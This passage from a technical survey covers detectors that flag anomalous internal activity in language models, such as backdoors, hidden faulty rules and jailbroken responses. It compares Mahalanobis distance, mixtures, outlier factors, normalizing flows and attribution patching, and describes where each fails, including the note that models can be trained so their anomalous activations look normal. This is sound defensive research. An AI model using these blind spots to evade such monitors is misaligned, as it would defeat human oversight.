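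Shrinkage makes the distance less sensitive in directions where normal activity hardly varies. If v̄ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, shrinkage raises a variance of 0.001 to about 0.101. When a hidden state moves by 0.1 in that direction, the change then counts as 0.3 standard deviations instead of 3.2. A variance of 50 becomes 45.1, which hardly changes that direction's contribution to the distance. Ledoit and Wolf's formula finds a good estimate of the covariance, but that estimate may not make the best detector.

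**Held-out calibration.** The operator can fit the detector on some of the trusted examples and choose the threshold from its scores on the others. This corrects the threshold, but it leaves fewer examples for fitting and doesn't improve how the detector ranks examples. If there are few trusted examples, the operator can instead leave out one at a time, refit the detector on the rest and score the one left out.

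*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) combines shrinkage with this leave-one-out method. Its detector computes a diagonal Mahalanobis distance for the change in the last token's hidden state from each layer to the next, which gives one score per layer (28 to 48, depending on the model). A second Mahalanobis distance, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, combines these scores. Only this second step needs a full covariance matrix, and it covers just a few dozen scores, so 200 trusted examples is a plausible sample size.

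Min and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 10%. In tests on backdoored models, the average rate was between 12.5% and 15.7% for each of four model architectures. They attribute the excess to random variation in a sample of 200. That explanation seems incomplete, since random variation should make the rate too low about as often as too high. As they describe it, the leave-one-out step refits only the combination of layer scores, so the means and standard deviations of the individual dimensions still come from all 200 examples, including the one left out. With 4,096 independent dimensions, this would make a calibration example's squared distance at one layer about 83 lower than a new example's, which is almost one standard deviation. Real dimensions are correlated, so the effect would be smaller, but it could explain part of the excess.

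With enough data, these repairs matter much less. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted a full covariance matrix to safe responses from each of six language models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They used roughly 165,000 responses per model and at most 4,096 dimensions. With that many responses per dimension, the average squared distance of new points would be only about 2.5% too high. Before inverting the matrix, they added a small constant to every variance. They tried five values from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the smallest worked best on all six models.

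The same researchers also fitted a separate covariance to each cluster of similar examples, using up to 400 selected sparse-autoencoder features. Each cluster had far fewer examples, and a constant of 0.1 worked best on every model except one, where 0.01 did. With a constant of 0.001, the AUROC fell to between 0.56 and 0.81.

### Which directions to keep

Keeping fewer directions reduces both dilution and estimation error, but choosing which ones to keep means guessing where anomalies will appear, because the trusted set contains none.

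One reason to keep the directions with the largest variance is that they are the easiest to estimate. Rippel and colleagues found that keeping only these directions lowered the false-positive rate but made the detector worse at finding defects.

Language models also provide some evidence. The 15-component policy detector of Rachmil and colleagues beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on Llama 3.1 8B as well as on Qwen2.5 7B, with an F1 of 74.3% against 65.8%. But the experiment had at most 80 examples per category, so it shows only that 15 components can be better than a badly estimated full covariance matrix, not whether the low-variance directions would have helped with enough data.

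Other researchers have found the most useful signal in those same directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied an image classifier with 512 features in its final layer. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as outliers. The first nine principal components held about 70% of the variance.

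| Components used | AUROC for outliers | Accuracy at classifying normal images |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.939 | 94.1% |
| First 9 | 0.881 | 94.1% |
| 10th to 512th | 0.941 | 20.5% |

The nine largest components held everything needed to classify the images, and the detector did slightly better without them. This may be because training does little to make activations vary along the other 503 directions on normal images, so an input whose activations do vary along them stands out. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that outliers varied more than normal images even along components with little variance. A sum over hundreds of directions detects this kind of broad disturbance well.

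Rippel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about product defects. At their best layer, the full Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 85.1% when they ignored correlations and 82.9% for plain distance. They found that the components that varied little across normal photographs were crucial. They used small sets of normal photographs, with shrinkage, so low-variance directions can be useful without a huge sample.

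For language models, Min and colleagues say the clearest anomalies appear in low-variance dimensions of the change between layers. Their detector divides each dimension by its own standard deviation to bring these out. On Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, it missed fewer than 1% of backdoor attacks on average but flagged about 15% of normal prompts. This supports their claim only indirectly, because the detector uses all the dimensions, not just the low-variance ones. Chen and colleagues' preference for the smallest constant also supports it. A larger constant suppresses the low-variance directions, and the detector did better when those directions kept their weight.

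These findings are compatible. Truncation is sensible with 80 examples and thousands of dimensions, because the small variances can't be estimated. With many examples per dimension, there is little reason to discard the low-variance directions, unless the anomaly is narrow and lies in a high-variance direction. An operator could also score the high-variance and low-variance directions separately and flag an example if either score is high, but each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm.

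### Very large dimensions and nearly equal distances

In many transformers, a few dimensions of the residual stream take values far larger than the rest at some token positions. Rachmil and colleagues also found very uneven variances in the raw activations of their models. This unevenness affects many of the repairs and alternatives to the full Mahalanobis distance, though it wouldn't affect the full distance itself if the covariance matrix were exact.

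Suppose that four of 4,096 dimensions each have a variance of 10,000 and the others have an average variance of 1. The four large dimensions would account for 91% of the average squared Euclidean distance from the mean. They would also take up four of the top 15 principal components, whether or not they carried any useful information.

Dimensions with very large variances also distort shrinkage. They raise the average variance from 1 to about 10.8, so with ρ = 0.1, shrinkage adds about 1.08 to every variance instead of 0.1. The deviation that counted as 0.3 standard deviations in the earlier example now counts as 0.1. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before shrinking avoids this. Normalising the length of each hidden state, as Müller and Hein recommend for image classifiers, rescales all the dimensions according to a few of them if those few determine most of the length.

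The typical size of activations also differed by a factor of up to 34 among the six models that Chen and colleagues tested. A constant of 0.1 added to the variances might therefore be substantial for one model and negligible for another.

A separate problem affects detectors that compare an example with its neighbours, such as the local outlier factor. In two dimensions, the distance between two independent points from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so some pairs are much closer than others. In 4,096 dimensions, it averages 90.5 with a standard deviation of only 1. Among 1,000 trusted points, the nearest to a new point will typically be about 88 away and the farthest about 93. Shifting the new point by 3 standard deviations along one direction changes a typical distance by only 0.05, so the choice of nearest neighbours is mostly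 noise.

Chen and colleagues cite Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001) and Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) for the view that detectors trained only on normal data perform poorly in high-dimensional spaces. But distances become nearly uniform only when the dimensions vary more or less independently. If the data form distinct groups that differ in many dimensions, points in the same group stay noticeably closer to each other than to points in other groups. In the comparison by Rachmil and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour detector reached an F1 of 78.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 67.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. On Llama 3.1 8B, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 66.2% and the Mahalanobis distance 65.8%.

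### When activity fills fewer dimensions

A model's activity may not use all the available dimensions. Chen and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to turn each activation into 16,384 features, then counted how many principal components it takes to explain 90% of the variance in safe responses. The count was 72 for Llama 3 8B, 43 for Qwen3 8B and 78 for GPT-oss 20B. It was typically about 20 within clusters of similar responses, and they use this finding to build a different kind of detector.

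These counts describe autoencoder features and may not carry over to raw activations. If they did, neighbour-based detectors that use plain distance would benefit, because most of the distance between two points would come from a few dozen directions. The full Mahalanobis distance would not benefit, because whitening gives every direction the same variance. A direction with a tiny share of the original variance then contributes as much to D² as the direction with the largest share.

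As an illustration, suppose that 72 directions out of 4,096 hold 90% of the variance, with a variance of 1 each, and the other 4,024 have a variance of 0.002 each. The 4,024 small directions still make up 98% of the average squared distance. A shift of 3 standard deviations along a single direction then gives these AUROCs, assuming exact estimates:

| Scoring rule | Shift in a large direction | Shift in a small direction |
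|---|---|---|
| Full distance | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Top 72 components | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Other 4,024 components | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Full distance, with 0.02 added to each variance | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Low effective dimension therefore helps a Mahalanobis detector only if the detector drops or suppresses the low-variance directions and the anomaly lies in the high-variance ones. Adding a constant to each variance gives most of the benefit of dropping directions without completely removing any. None of the four rules does much better than guessing on a narrow anomaly in a low-variance direction.

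Measured results on recent models are much better than the ones in this table. Chen and colleagues tested their full-covariance detector on harmful, toxic and jailbroken responses. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.91 on the five larger models and 0.76 on the smallest, Qwen2 1.5B. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught between 41% and 64% of unsafe responses from the larger models. They had at least about 40 examples per dimension, so estimation error was small. Harmful responses also differ from safe ones in subject, tone and vocabulary, so they probably shift the hidden state in many directions at once, which makes dilution a much smaller problem than it would be for a single hidden rule.

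## Do density models and normalizing flows describe normal activity better?

Mahalanobis distance treats normal activity as a single ellipsoid, so in the yes-or-no example it gave its lowest score to a point at 0, midway between the two clusters. Gaussian mixtures, the local outlier factor and normalizing flows can fit more complicated shapes. But they all assume that unusual computation produces activations in regions where normal ones are improbable. Researchers have tested the same assumption on images, where it sometimes failed badly.

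### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes the data with K ellipsoids instead of one:

p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K).

Here N(x; μ, Σ) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance Σ, and π_k is the share of the data that belongs to component k. The usual fitting method, expectation–maximization, first computes the probability that each trusted example came from each component, then recomputes each component's share, mean and covariance, weighting the examples by those probabilities. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change. The anomaly score is −log p(x).

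In the yes-or-no example, a mixture with two equal components gives a point at +10 a score of 1.6 and a point at 0 a score of 50.9. Lee and colleagues' distance to the nearest class mean works similarly, but it takes its groups from labels instead of finding them in the data as a mixture does.

Each component, however, needs its own covariance matrix, estimated from only part of the trusted set. With 4,096 dimensions and ten components, the model has about 84 million covariance entries. This worsens the estimation problems of a single ellipsoid, unless the components share a covariance matrix or the detector first reduces the number of dimensions. The operator also has to choose K and a starting point. Chen and colleagues tuned both when they used a mixture as a baseline for detecting unsafe responses.

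Johnston and colleagues used a mixture of two Gaussians for offline detection. They fitted one to the trusted set and the other to the unlabelled test batch, then repeatedly reassigned the test examples between the two and refitted both. If many anomalies share a mechanism, the second Gaussian can gradually come to fit them.

### The local outlier factor

A mixture still assumes that each group is an ellipsoid. The local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and colleagues published in 2000, makes no assumption about shape. Its measure of crowding comes from the distances between neighbours:

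1. For each trusted point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, its k-distance.
2. Find the k trusted points nearest to the new point. For each one, take either its distance from the new point or its own k-distance, whichever is larger. This is the reachability distance, and it stops tiny gaps between points from dominating the result.
3. Average these k reachability distances. The local density is 1 divided by the average.
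4. Compute the local density of each of the k neighbours in the same way, average them, and divide by the new point's local density.

A result near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, while a result well above 1 means it is more isolated than they are.

Suppose the trusted points are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which form a tight group, and 50, 60, 70 and 80, which form a loose one. Let k = 2, and take two new points, A = 8 and B = 90.

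- A's nearest neighbours are 3 and 2, at distances of 5 and 6. Both distances exceed the neighbours' own k-distances, so the average is 5.5. The corresponding average for each neighbour is 1.5. The local outlier factor is 5.5/1.5 ≈ 3.7.
- B's nearest neighbours are 80 and 70, at distances of 10 and 20. The k-distance of 80 is 20, so both reachability distances are 20. The average for each neighbour is 15, which gives 20/15 ≈ 1.3.

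B is farther from its neighbours than A is from its own, but gaps of that size are normal in the loose group. Mahalanobis distance would reverse the ranking, with 0.77 for A and 1.73 for B, because B is farther from the overall mean.

The local outlier factor needs no covariance matrix, but it usually relies on Euclidean distance, which can be unreliable in thousands of dimensions. On Johnston and colleagues' quirky models, the local outlier factor tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers as Mahalanobis distance.

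### How a normalizing flow works

A normalizing flow is an invertible function f, built from neural networks, that turns an activation x into a vector z = f(x) of the same length. Training adjusts f until the z vectors follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The density of the original activation then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

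log p(x) = log p(f(x)) + log |det J|.

The p on the right is the density of the simple distribution, so the first term measures how ordinary the transformed point is. J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each coordinate of f(x) changes with each coordinate of x. Its determinant is the factor by which f expands volume around x. If f spreads out the region around x to fit the simple distribution, the points there were tightly packed, so the second term raises the density.

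Whitening is a very simple flow that expands volume by the same factor everywhere. The second term is therefore the constant −½ log det(Σ), and the formula reduces to the Gaussian density behind Mahalanobis distance. A neural flow can stretch some regions more than others, which lets it map curved or clustered data onto a round Gaussian.

Many flows consist of coupling layers, which keep the determinant easy to compute. A coupling layer splits the vector into two halves and leaves the first unchanged. Neural networks read the first half and output a shift t and a log-scale s for each coordinate of the second half:

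new second half = (second half + t) × exp(s).

If x = (2, 3) and the networks take the 2 as input and output t = −1 and s = 0.5, the layer outputs (2, (3 − 1) × e^0.5) ≈ (2, 3.30). Because the 2 is unchanged, the same networks can recompute t and s to undo the step. The log-determinant is the sum of the s values, here 0.5. Later layers swap the roles of the coordinates so that all of them change.

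Training maximises the average of log p(x) over the training examples. Sending every example to the centre of the Gaussian would maximise the first term, but it would also shrink volumes towards zero and make the second term very negative, so training has to balance the two. The detector scores a new activation by computing −log p(x), and the operator can choose a threshold using trusted examples held out from training.

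### Images that looked too probable

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether generative models give unfamiliar images a low density. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They reported the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

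| Images | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.589 |

The flow, which was trained on CIFAR-10, assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. The gap was about 3,300 bits per image, summed over 3,072 dimensions. A detector that flagged low-density images would therefore have rated the house numbers as more normal than the CIFAR-10 photographs. The same failure appeared with two other kinds of generative model and with several other pairs of datasets. Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

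The transformed house numbers were slightly less probable than the transformed CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but their higher volume term more than made up for this. The volume term can't be the only cause, though, because the problem remained when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow whose volume term was the same for every image. They explain that flow's result by saying that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, with a similar mean and a smaller variance. Making an image greyer, which lowers its contrast, also raised its density.

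*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes the failure more to what the coupling layers learn. In an image flow, each layer predicts some pixels from others. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whatever the image shows, so the predictions are accurate on unfamiliar images too. Accurate predictions let the layer use a large scale factor without moving z far from the centre, which raises the density. The flows could tell the datasets apart when Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained them to, but ordinary training on one dataset did little to encourage this.

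Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath (2021) attributed density models' failures at anomaly detection to errors in the fitted density. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) say this argument assumes that the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then assign zero density to every image of a house number. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make the two distributions overlap.

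It is unclear how far these results apply to hidden states. Hidden states have no neighbouring pixels, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows detected unfamiliar images better when trained on high-level features from image networks. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) found in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* that an image classifier's errors tended to occur where its features had a low density. This partly supports the shared assumption, although a normal process can produce a wrong answer. The explanation based on variance, however, would apply to any kind of data, so an unusual process that produced activations with a similar mean and less variation would also look too probable.

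Later work has found limits to the problem but has not solved it. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why the failure is rare in tables of measurements. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that covers particle physics, still warns that flows can give unfamiliar data a higher density than their training data, and links this to low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses a flow to detect attempts to copy an intrusion-detection system by querying it. Low density indicated an attack in that setting, but the paper cautions that whether to flag low or high density has to be calibrated for each model and dataset. This calibration requires either known anomalies or a guess about them, and a developer worried about a new mechanism can only guess.

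### Typical sets

One proposed remedy is to flag densities that are too high as well as those that are too low, because in many dimensions examples can be very rare where the density is highest. For a whitened Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the density is highest at the mean, where it is about e^2,048 times the density at a typical example. But the region near the mean is so small that hardly any examples fall there. Nearly all of them lie in a thin shell about √4,096 = 64 from the mean, give or take 0.7.

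Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that this explained the failure with house numbers. For a single example, the typical set consists of the points for which

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution and ε is a small tolerance. For a Gaussian, this becomes ½|D² − d| ≤ ε, so an activation very close to the mean is as suspicious as one far outside the shell. Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test for a batch of examples. The test compares the batch's average −log p(x) with the training average and sets the tolerance by resampling held-out data.

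If an unusual process reduces the variance of every whitened coordinate by 10%, the average squared Mahalanobis distance, D², falls from 4,096 to about 3,686. Ranking examples by Mahalanobis distance then makes anomalous examples look more normal than normal ones in nearly every comparison, with an AUROC below 0.001. Ranking them by |D² − 4,096|, the deviation from the normal average, raises the AUROC above 0.99.

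The test detected unfamiliar images in several cases where density had failed, but for the same pair of datasets, the results varied drastically with the generative model. Because the test depends on a single number, it would also rate the whitened vector (64, 0, 0, …, 0), which has D² = 4,096, as perfectly typical, even though its first coordinate is 64 standard deviations from the mean. Kirichenko and colleagues note more generally that the test must fail when unfamiliar data have a similar spread of likelihoods to familiar data.

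They add that a batch test normally assumes the examples in a batch are either all familiar or all unfamiliar, which is rarely realistic. *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (2026) checks whether a sequence of transformed points follows the distribution that the flow was trained to produce, rather than relying on likelihood alone. This can reveal anomalies even in high-density regions. But it also pools evidence over many points, which a detector judging one hidden state at one token position doesn't have.

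### Why density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise a more basic objection, which applies even to a perfect density model. Density measures probability per unit of volume, so changing the coordinates can change which points look improbable.

Suppose that in normal activity, a quantity x follows the exponential distribution, with density p(x) = e^(−x) for x ≥ 0. Replace x with u = 1 − e^(−x), which loses no information because the change is invertible. Since du/dx = e^(−x), the density of u is e^(−x)/e^(−x) = 1, so u is uniform between 0 and 1. If we instead replace x with v = (1 − e^(−2x))/2, which is also invertible, then dv/dx = e^(−2x) and the density of v is e^(−x)/e^(−2x) = e^x.

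| Point | Density in x | Density in u | Density in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.905 | 1 | 1.11 |
| x = 5 | 0.007 | 1 | 148 |

In the original coordinate, x = 5 looks like the anomaly. With u, every point has the same density, so density cannot separate them. The typicality test fails too, because every point has exactly the average log-density. With v, the order of the points by density is reversed.

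Le Lan and Dinh prove that, if a density is positive everywhere, an invertible change of coordinates can rank the points by density in almost any order. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution the same. Mapping activations onto a standard Gaussian is therefore not enough to determine which of them are anomalous.

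How much the choice of coordinates matters for hidden states depends on which changes of coordinates are reasonable. An affine map, such as a rotation or rescaling of the whole space, multiplies every density by the same factor and so preserves their ranking. These are arguably the natural changes to consider, because a transformer mostly reads its residual stream through linear maps. But many transformers also normalise the length of the vector before a layer reads it, and Müller and Hein's results with image classifiers show that such a nonlinear step can change a detector's performance.

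A reference distribution removes the dependence. The detector computes the ratio

r(x) = p_trusted(x)/p_reference(x)

and flags examples with a low ratio. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same |det J|, which cancels. In the exponential example, let the reference density be ½e^(−x/2). The ratio is then 2e^(−x/2), which is 1.90 at x = 0.1 and 0.16 at x = 5. With u, the trusted density becomes 1 and the reference density becomes ½e^(x/2), so the ratio is still 2e^(−x/2).

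A density ratio requires choosing a reference distribution, which amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh note that ordinary density scoring makes such a guess too, because it is equivalent to a ratio with a uniform reference in whatever coordinates the data have. The relative Mahalanobis distance uses a Gaussian fitted to all classes as its reference. For offline detection, Johnston and colleagues used a Gaussian fitted to the test batch. An online detector cannot do this, but it might instead use activations from a broad sample of text.

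### Generative models of language-model activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained large generative models on a billion residual-stream vectors from the middle layers of 1- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models running on web text. They used flow matching, a form of diffusion that mixes each activation with random noise and trains a network to predict the direction from the activation to the noise. Following the predictions backwards from pure noise produces new activations.

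Luo and colleagues measured the quality of generated activations with the Fréchet distance, for which lower is better. For the smaller Llama model, the distance was 0.53 between generated and real activations and 0.22 between two samples of real activations. But this measure compares only means and covariances, so samples from a single fitted Gaussian might do just as well. On the larger model, they also mixed real activations half and half with noise, restored them with their diffusion model and put them back into Llama. Llama's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 when they substituted reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. They didn't compare either result with a fitted Gaussian, so it is hard to tell how much their model improves on one.

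Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, but they did not test this. A model trained on general web text would learn what is normal for web text, not for a particular trusted set. That model could serve as the reference in a density ratio, with a second model fitted to the trusted examples. The second model would be difficult to train, since a trusted set might contain hundreds of examples instead of a billion.

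Other detectors avoid this problem by modelling only a small part of the activation:

- *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) compresses the final residual-stream vector to a few dimensions and fits a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that gives a density directly. The log-density is the anomaly score for detecting hallucinations.
- *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reduces each activation to its angle from a reference direction and fits a one-dimensional Gaussian to the angles of normal prompts. An angle that is unusually small or unusually large counts as a sign of a harmful prompt.

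Both can miss an anomaly in the parts of the activation they discard. They also target hallucinations and harmful prompts, which differ from a hidden mechanism that produces an ordinary-looking answer.

Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI applied normalizing flows to the activations of their quirky Llama models. Density under the flow was a poor anomaly score, while Mahalanobis distance on the flow's outputs did about as well as on the raw activations. The flows had been trained on activations from the original Llama model, and the researchers suspect that fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted the activations away from what the flows had learned. They were surprised that the two Mahalanobis scores performed so similarly. One possible explanation is that the flows acted almost like affine maps on these activations, which would leave Mahalanobis distance nearly unchanged.

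## Can comparing what drove an output reveal an unusual mechanism?

Distances and density models score an activation without accounting for how the rest of the network uses it. But two runs can have similar activations and use different parts of them. For instance, a quirky model might work out both the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer to every question, then choose between them at the end. Both answers would be in the activations whichever character the prompt named. EleutherAI, the research group that made the quirky models, raised this possibility in a follow-up report on detecting their anomalies. It expected that changing one of the answers inside the network would still affect the output differently depending on the character.

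A detector can compare influences on the output instead of raw activity. It can estimate how much each internal component contributed, or test whether the output depends on the same parameters as the model's outputs on trusted examples.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures a component's influence directly. A researcher runs the model, replaces one internal activation a with another value a′, lets the later layers recompute, and records the change in some output number S. Every component needs its own rerun, so covering all the attention heads in Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, would take 1,024 reruns per example.

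Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a cheaper substitute, estimates the change from a gradient:

ΔS ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂S/∂a.

The gradient ∂S/∂a gives the rate at which S changes with each coordinate of a. The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A single backward pass yields the gradients for every component, so the number of passes needed no longer grows with the number of components.

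Suppose one attention head carries evidence for the correct answer and another carries evidence for the faulty rule's answer. Each head's activation is a single number, and its replacement is that head's average, which is 1 for both heads.

| | Head 1 (correct answer) | Head 2 (faulty rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation a, both runs | 3 | 2 |
| Replacement a′ | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, normal run | 0.9 | 0.1 |
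| Gradient, anomalous run | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Estimated effect, normal run | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Estimated effect, anomalous run | −0.2 | −0.9 |

Each of the two activations has the same value in both runs, so no scoring rule could separate the runs from those values alone. But the estimated effects differ clearly between the runs.

Something elsewhere in the network must also differ, or the gradients would be equal. The residual-stream vectors at one layer, taken over all token positions, determine everything that happens afterwards, including the gradients, so attributions contain no information that the activations lack. But they weight that information by its relevance to S, so a direction that doesn't influence S gets an effect of zero however much it varies.

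Using one effect per head also reduces the number of features per layer, from 4,096 to 32 in Mistral 7B. In the ideal Gaussian case, Mahalanobis distance detects a shift of 3 standard deviations in one coordinate with an AUROC of about 0.76 in 32 dimensions, compared with 0.53 in 4,096. The reduction helps only if the anomaly still shows up in the 32 numbers.

### Turning effects into features

EleutherAI's quirky models answer yes-or-no questions, so S was the difference between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No". Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The researchers estimated how replacing each attention head's activation would affect S and collected the effects for each layer into a vector. They scored these vectors as they would score activations, for example with Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor. Johnston and colleagues believe they were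 the first to use attribution patching to make features for this kind of detection.

The replacement determines what an effect measures. EleutherAI tried two:

- **Mean.** The head's activation becomes its average activation. The effect then estimates how much the head's departure from its usual behaviour mattered to the answer.
- **Principal components.** The activation moves to its average along the head's top ten principal components. This can give several effects per head, which may distinguish departures that the mean replacement would merge into one number.

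A simpler variant replaces nothing and uses the length of the gradient at each head. This length measures how sensitive the output is to the head, regardless of what the head is doing.

EleutherAI also built features it called probe shift. The researchers trained a linear probe on trusted examples to predict the model's final output from an intermediate layer. They then used attribution patching to estimate how replacing an earlier activation would change the model's output and the probe's output. Each feature is the difference between these two effects.

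On trusted examples, the probe and the model should mostly respond to the same changes. Suppose that replacing Head 1's activation lowers the model's output by 1.8 and the probe's by 1.7, a difference of −0.1. In the anomalous run, the probe may still read the correct answer, so its output falls by 1.7 again. But the model is now using the faulty rule, so its output falls by only 0.2, and the difference becomes 1.5. Probe shift measures whether the model's answer still depends on the things that used to predict it. Johnston and colleagues describe the same features slightly differently, as an estimate of how much interventions could reduce the probe's accuracy.

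These features may respond to something other than the mechanism itself. EleutherAI researchers plotted them for questions about whether a city's population exceeds some number. A pattern that separated normal from anomalous examples was visible at layer 4 and in every later layer they plotted. They suggest that some replacement in layer 1 might remove the label "Bob", the name of the character who uses the faulty rule, and so affect probes throughout the network. If so, a detector could be responding to the processing of the name, which is only the start of the unusual process.

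### When the linear estimate is wrong

Attribution patching assumes that S changes at a constant rate between a and a′. Let S = a², with a = 1 and a′ = 3. The gradient at a is 2, so the estimated change is (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. The true change is 9 − 1 = 8.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse this error for language models. With δ = a′ − a, it equals

½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder,

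where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of S. In the example, H is 2 and δ is 2, so the first term is 4, which is the whole error. Zhang and Wang propose dividing the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. Here the score is 4/4 = 1, which means the error may be as large as the estimate.

They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, not from curvature at the patched component. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Adding the missing term reduces the error and requires one more backward pass. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested one suspected cause, the step that normalises a vector before a layer reads it. Removing that step from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, did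 not make attribution patching more accurate.

The accuracy of these estimates varies widely. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that estimated effects for connections between components explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about double their true size. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, which suggests that measuring a few components exactly could help. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the estimates and the true effects in one robot-control model.

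A detector can tolerate some estimation error. If every estimate is double the true value, the trusted effects are too, and Mahalanobis distance cancels the factor. Errors that vary unpredictably are worse because they widen the normal range and can hide an anomaly.

An estimate that stays near zero is even worse. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a known case, saturated attention, in which a head gives almost all its weight to some tokens and almost none to others. Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.001. Raising its score by 7 would raise the weight to about 0.52, but the linear estimate is only 0.008. A head that gives almost all its attention to a trigger word could likewise appear to have little influence, because small changes would not shift its attention.

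### Choosing components and expecting a pattern

Measuring the effects of attention heads can't reveal a mechanism that works through other parts of the network. EleutherAI found a likely example by patching connections between components, again with a linear estimate. The researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the character was Alice, who answers correctly, or Bob. They estimated how replacing one component's output would change the answer through its effect on a particular later component. For several datasets, a connection between the multilayer perceptrons of layers 30 and 31 appeared to play a large role in switching between the characters. Patching attention heads alone could not have found this connection, because a multilayer perceptron is a separate part of the layer that processes each token position on its own. A detector could not have found it this way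 either, because the search requires known anomalous prompts.

S is also easier to choose here than usual, because a yes-or-no answer has an obvious pair of logits to compare. No single number captures the meaning of an open-ended reply, so a detector that used the logit of one token might miss an influence on the rest of the reply.

Finally, normal runs need to share a pattern of effects, and they may not even when the mechanism is the same. If a head supports "Yes" on one question and "No" on the next, replacing it lowers S in the first case and raises it in the second. Trusted effects can then form two clusters, which a single ellipsoid fits poorly. A trusted set with mostly one answer is worse, because a detector could hardly learn which changes in the effects were due to a new mechanism and which to a new answer. In EleutherAI's science questions, for example, the correct answer was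 "true" for over 95% of the easy examples used for training and "false" for over 95% of the hard test examples.

Attribution features did worse than activations on the quirky tasks overall. But with Mistral 7B, they worked well on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where activations were close to useless. Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROCs of an attribution detector and a Mahalanobis detector on activations had a correlation of 0.60 across datasets and layers, compared with 0.97 for two detectors that both used activations. This suggests that attributions provide partly separate evidence, but simply combining the features or scores did not improve detection.

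EleutherAI also tested activation and attribution features on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a classifier fail. Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8 with an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance with one trained to resist such images. Attribution features did slightly better than chance with the resistant classifier, but not well enough to be very useful for detection.

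### Functional attribution

Another method attributes an output to trusted examples instead of components. Developers or attackers can train a model so that its anomalous activations resemble normal ones, which is one reason to seek evidence from outside the activations. Keenan and colleagues obtain such evidence by making many small changes to the model's parameters and observing which outputs change together.

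Intuitively, damaging a mechanism should affect all the examples that use it. If a classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings, a change that weakens its wing detector should make it less confident about most aeroplanes. Different changes should affect an image that the classifier labels "aeroplane" only because of a hidden trigger.

The method works as follows:

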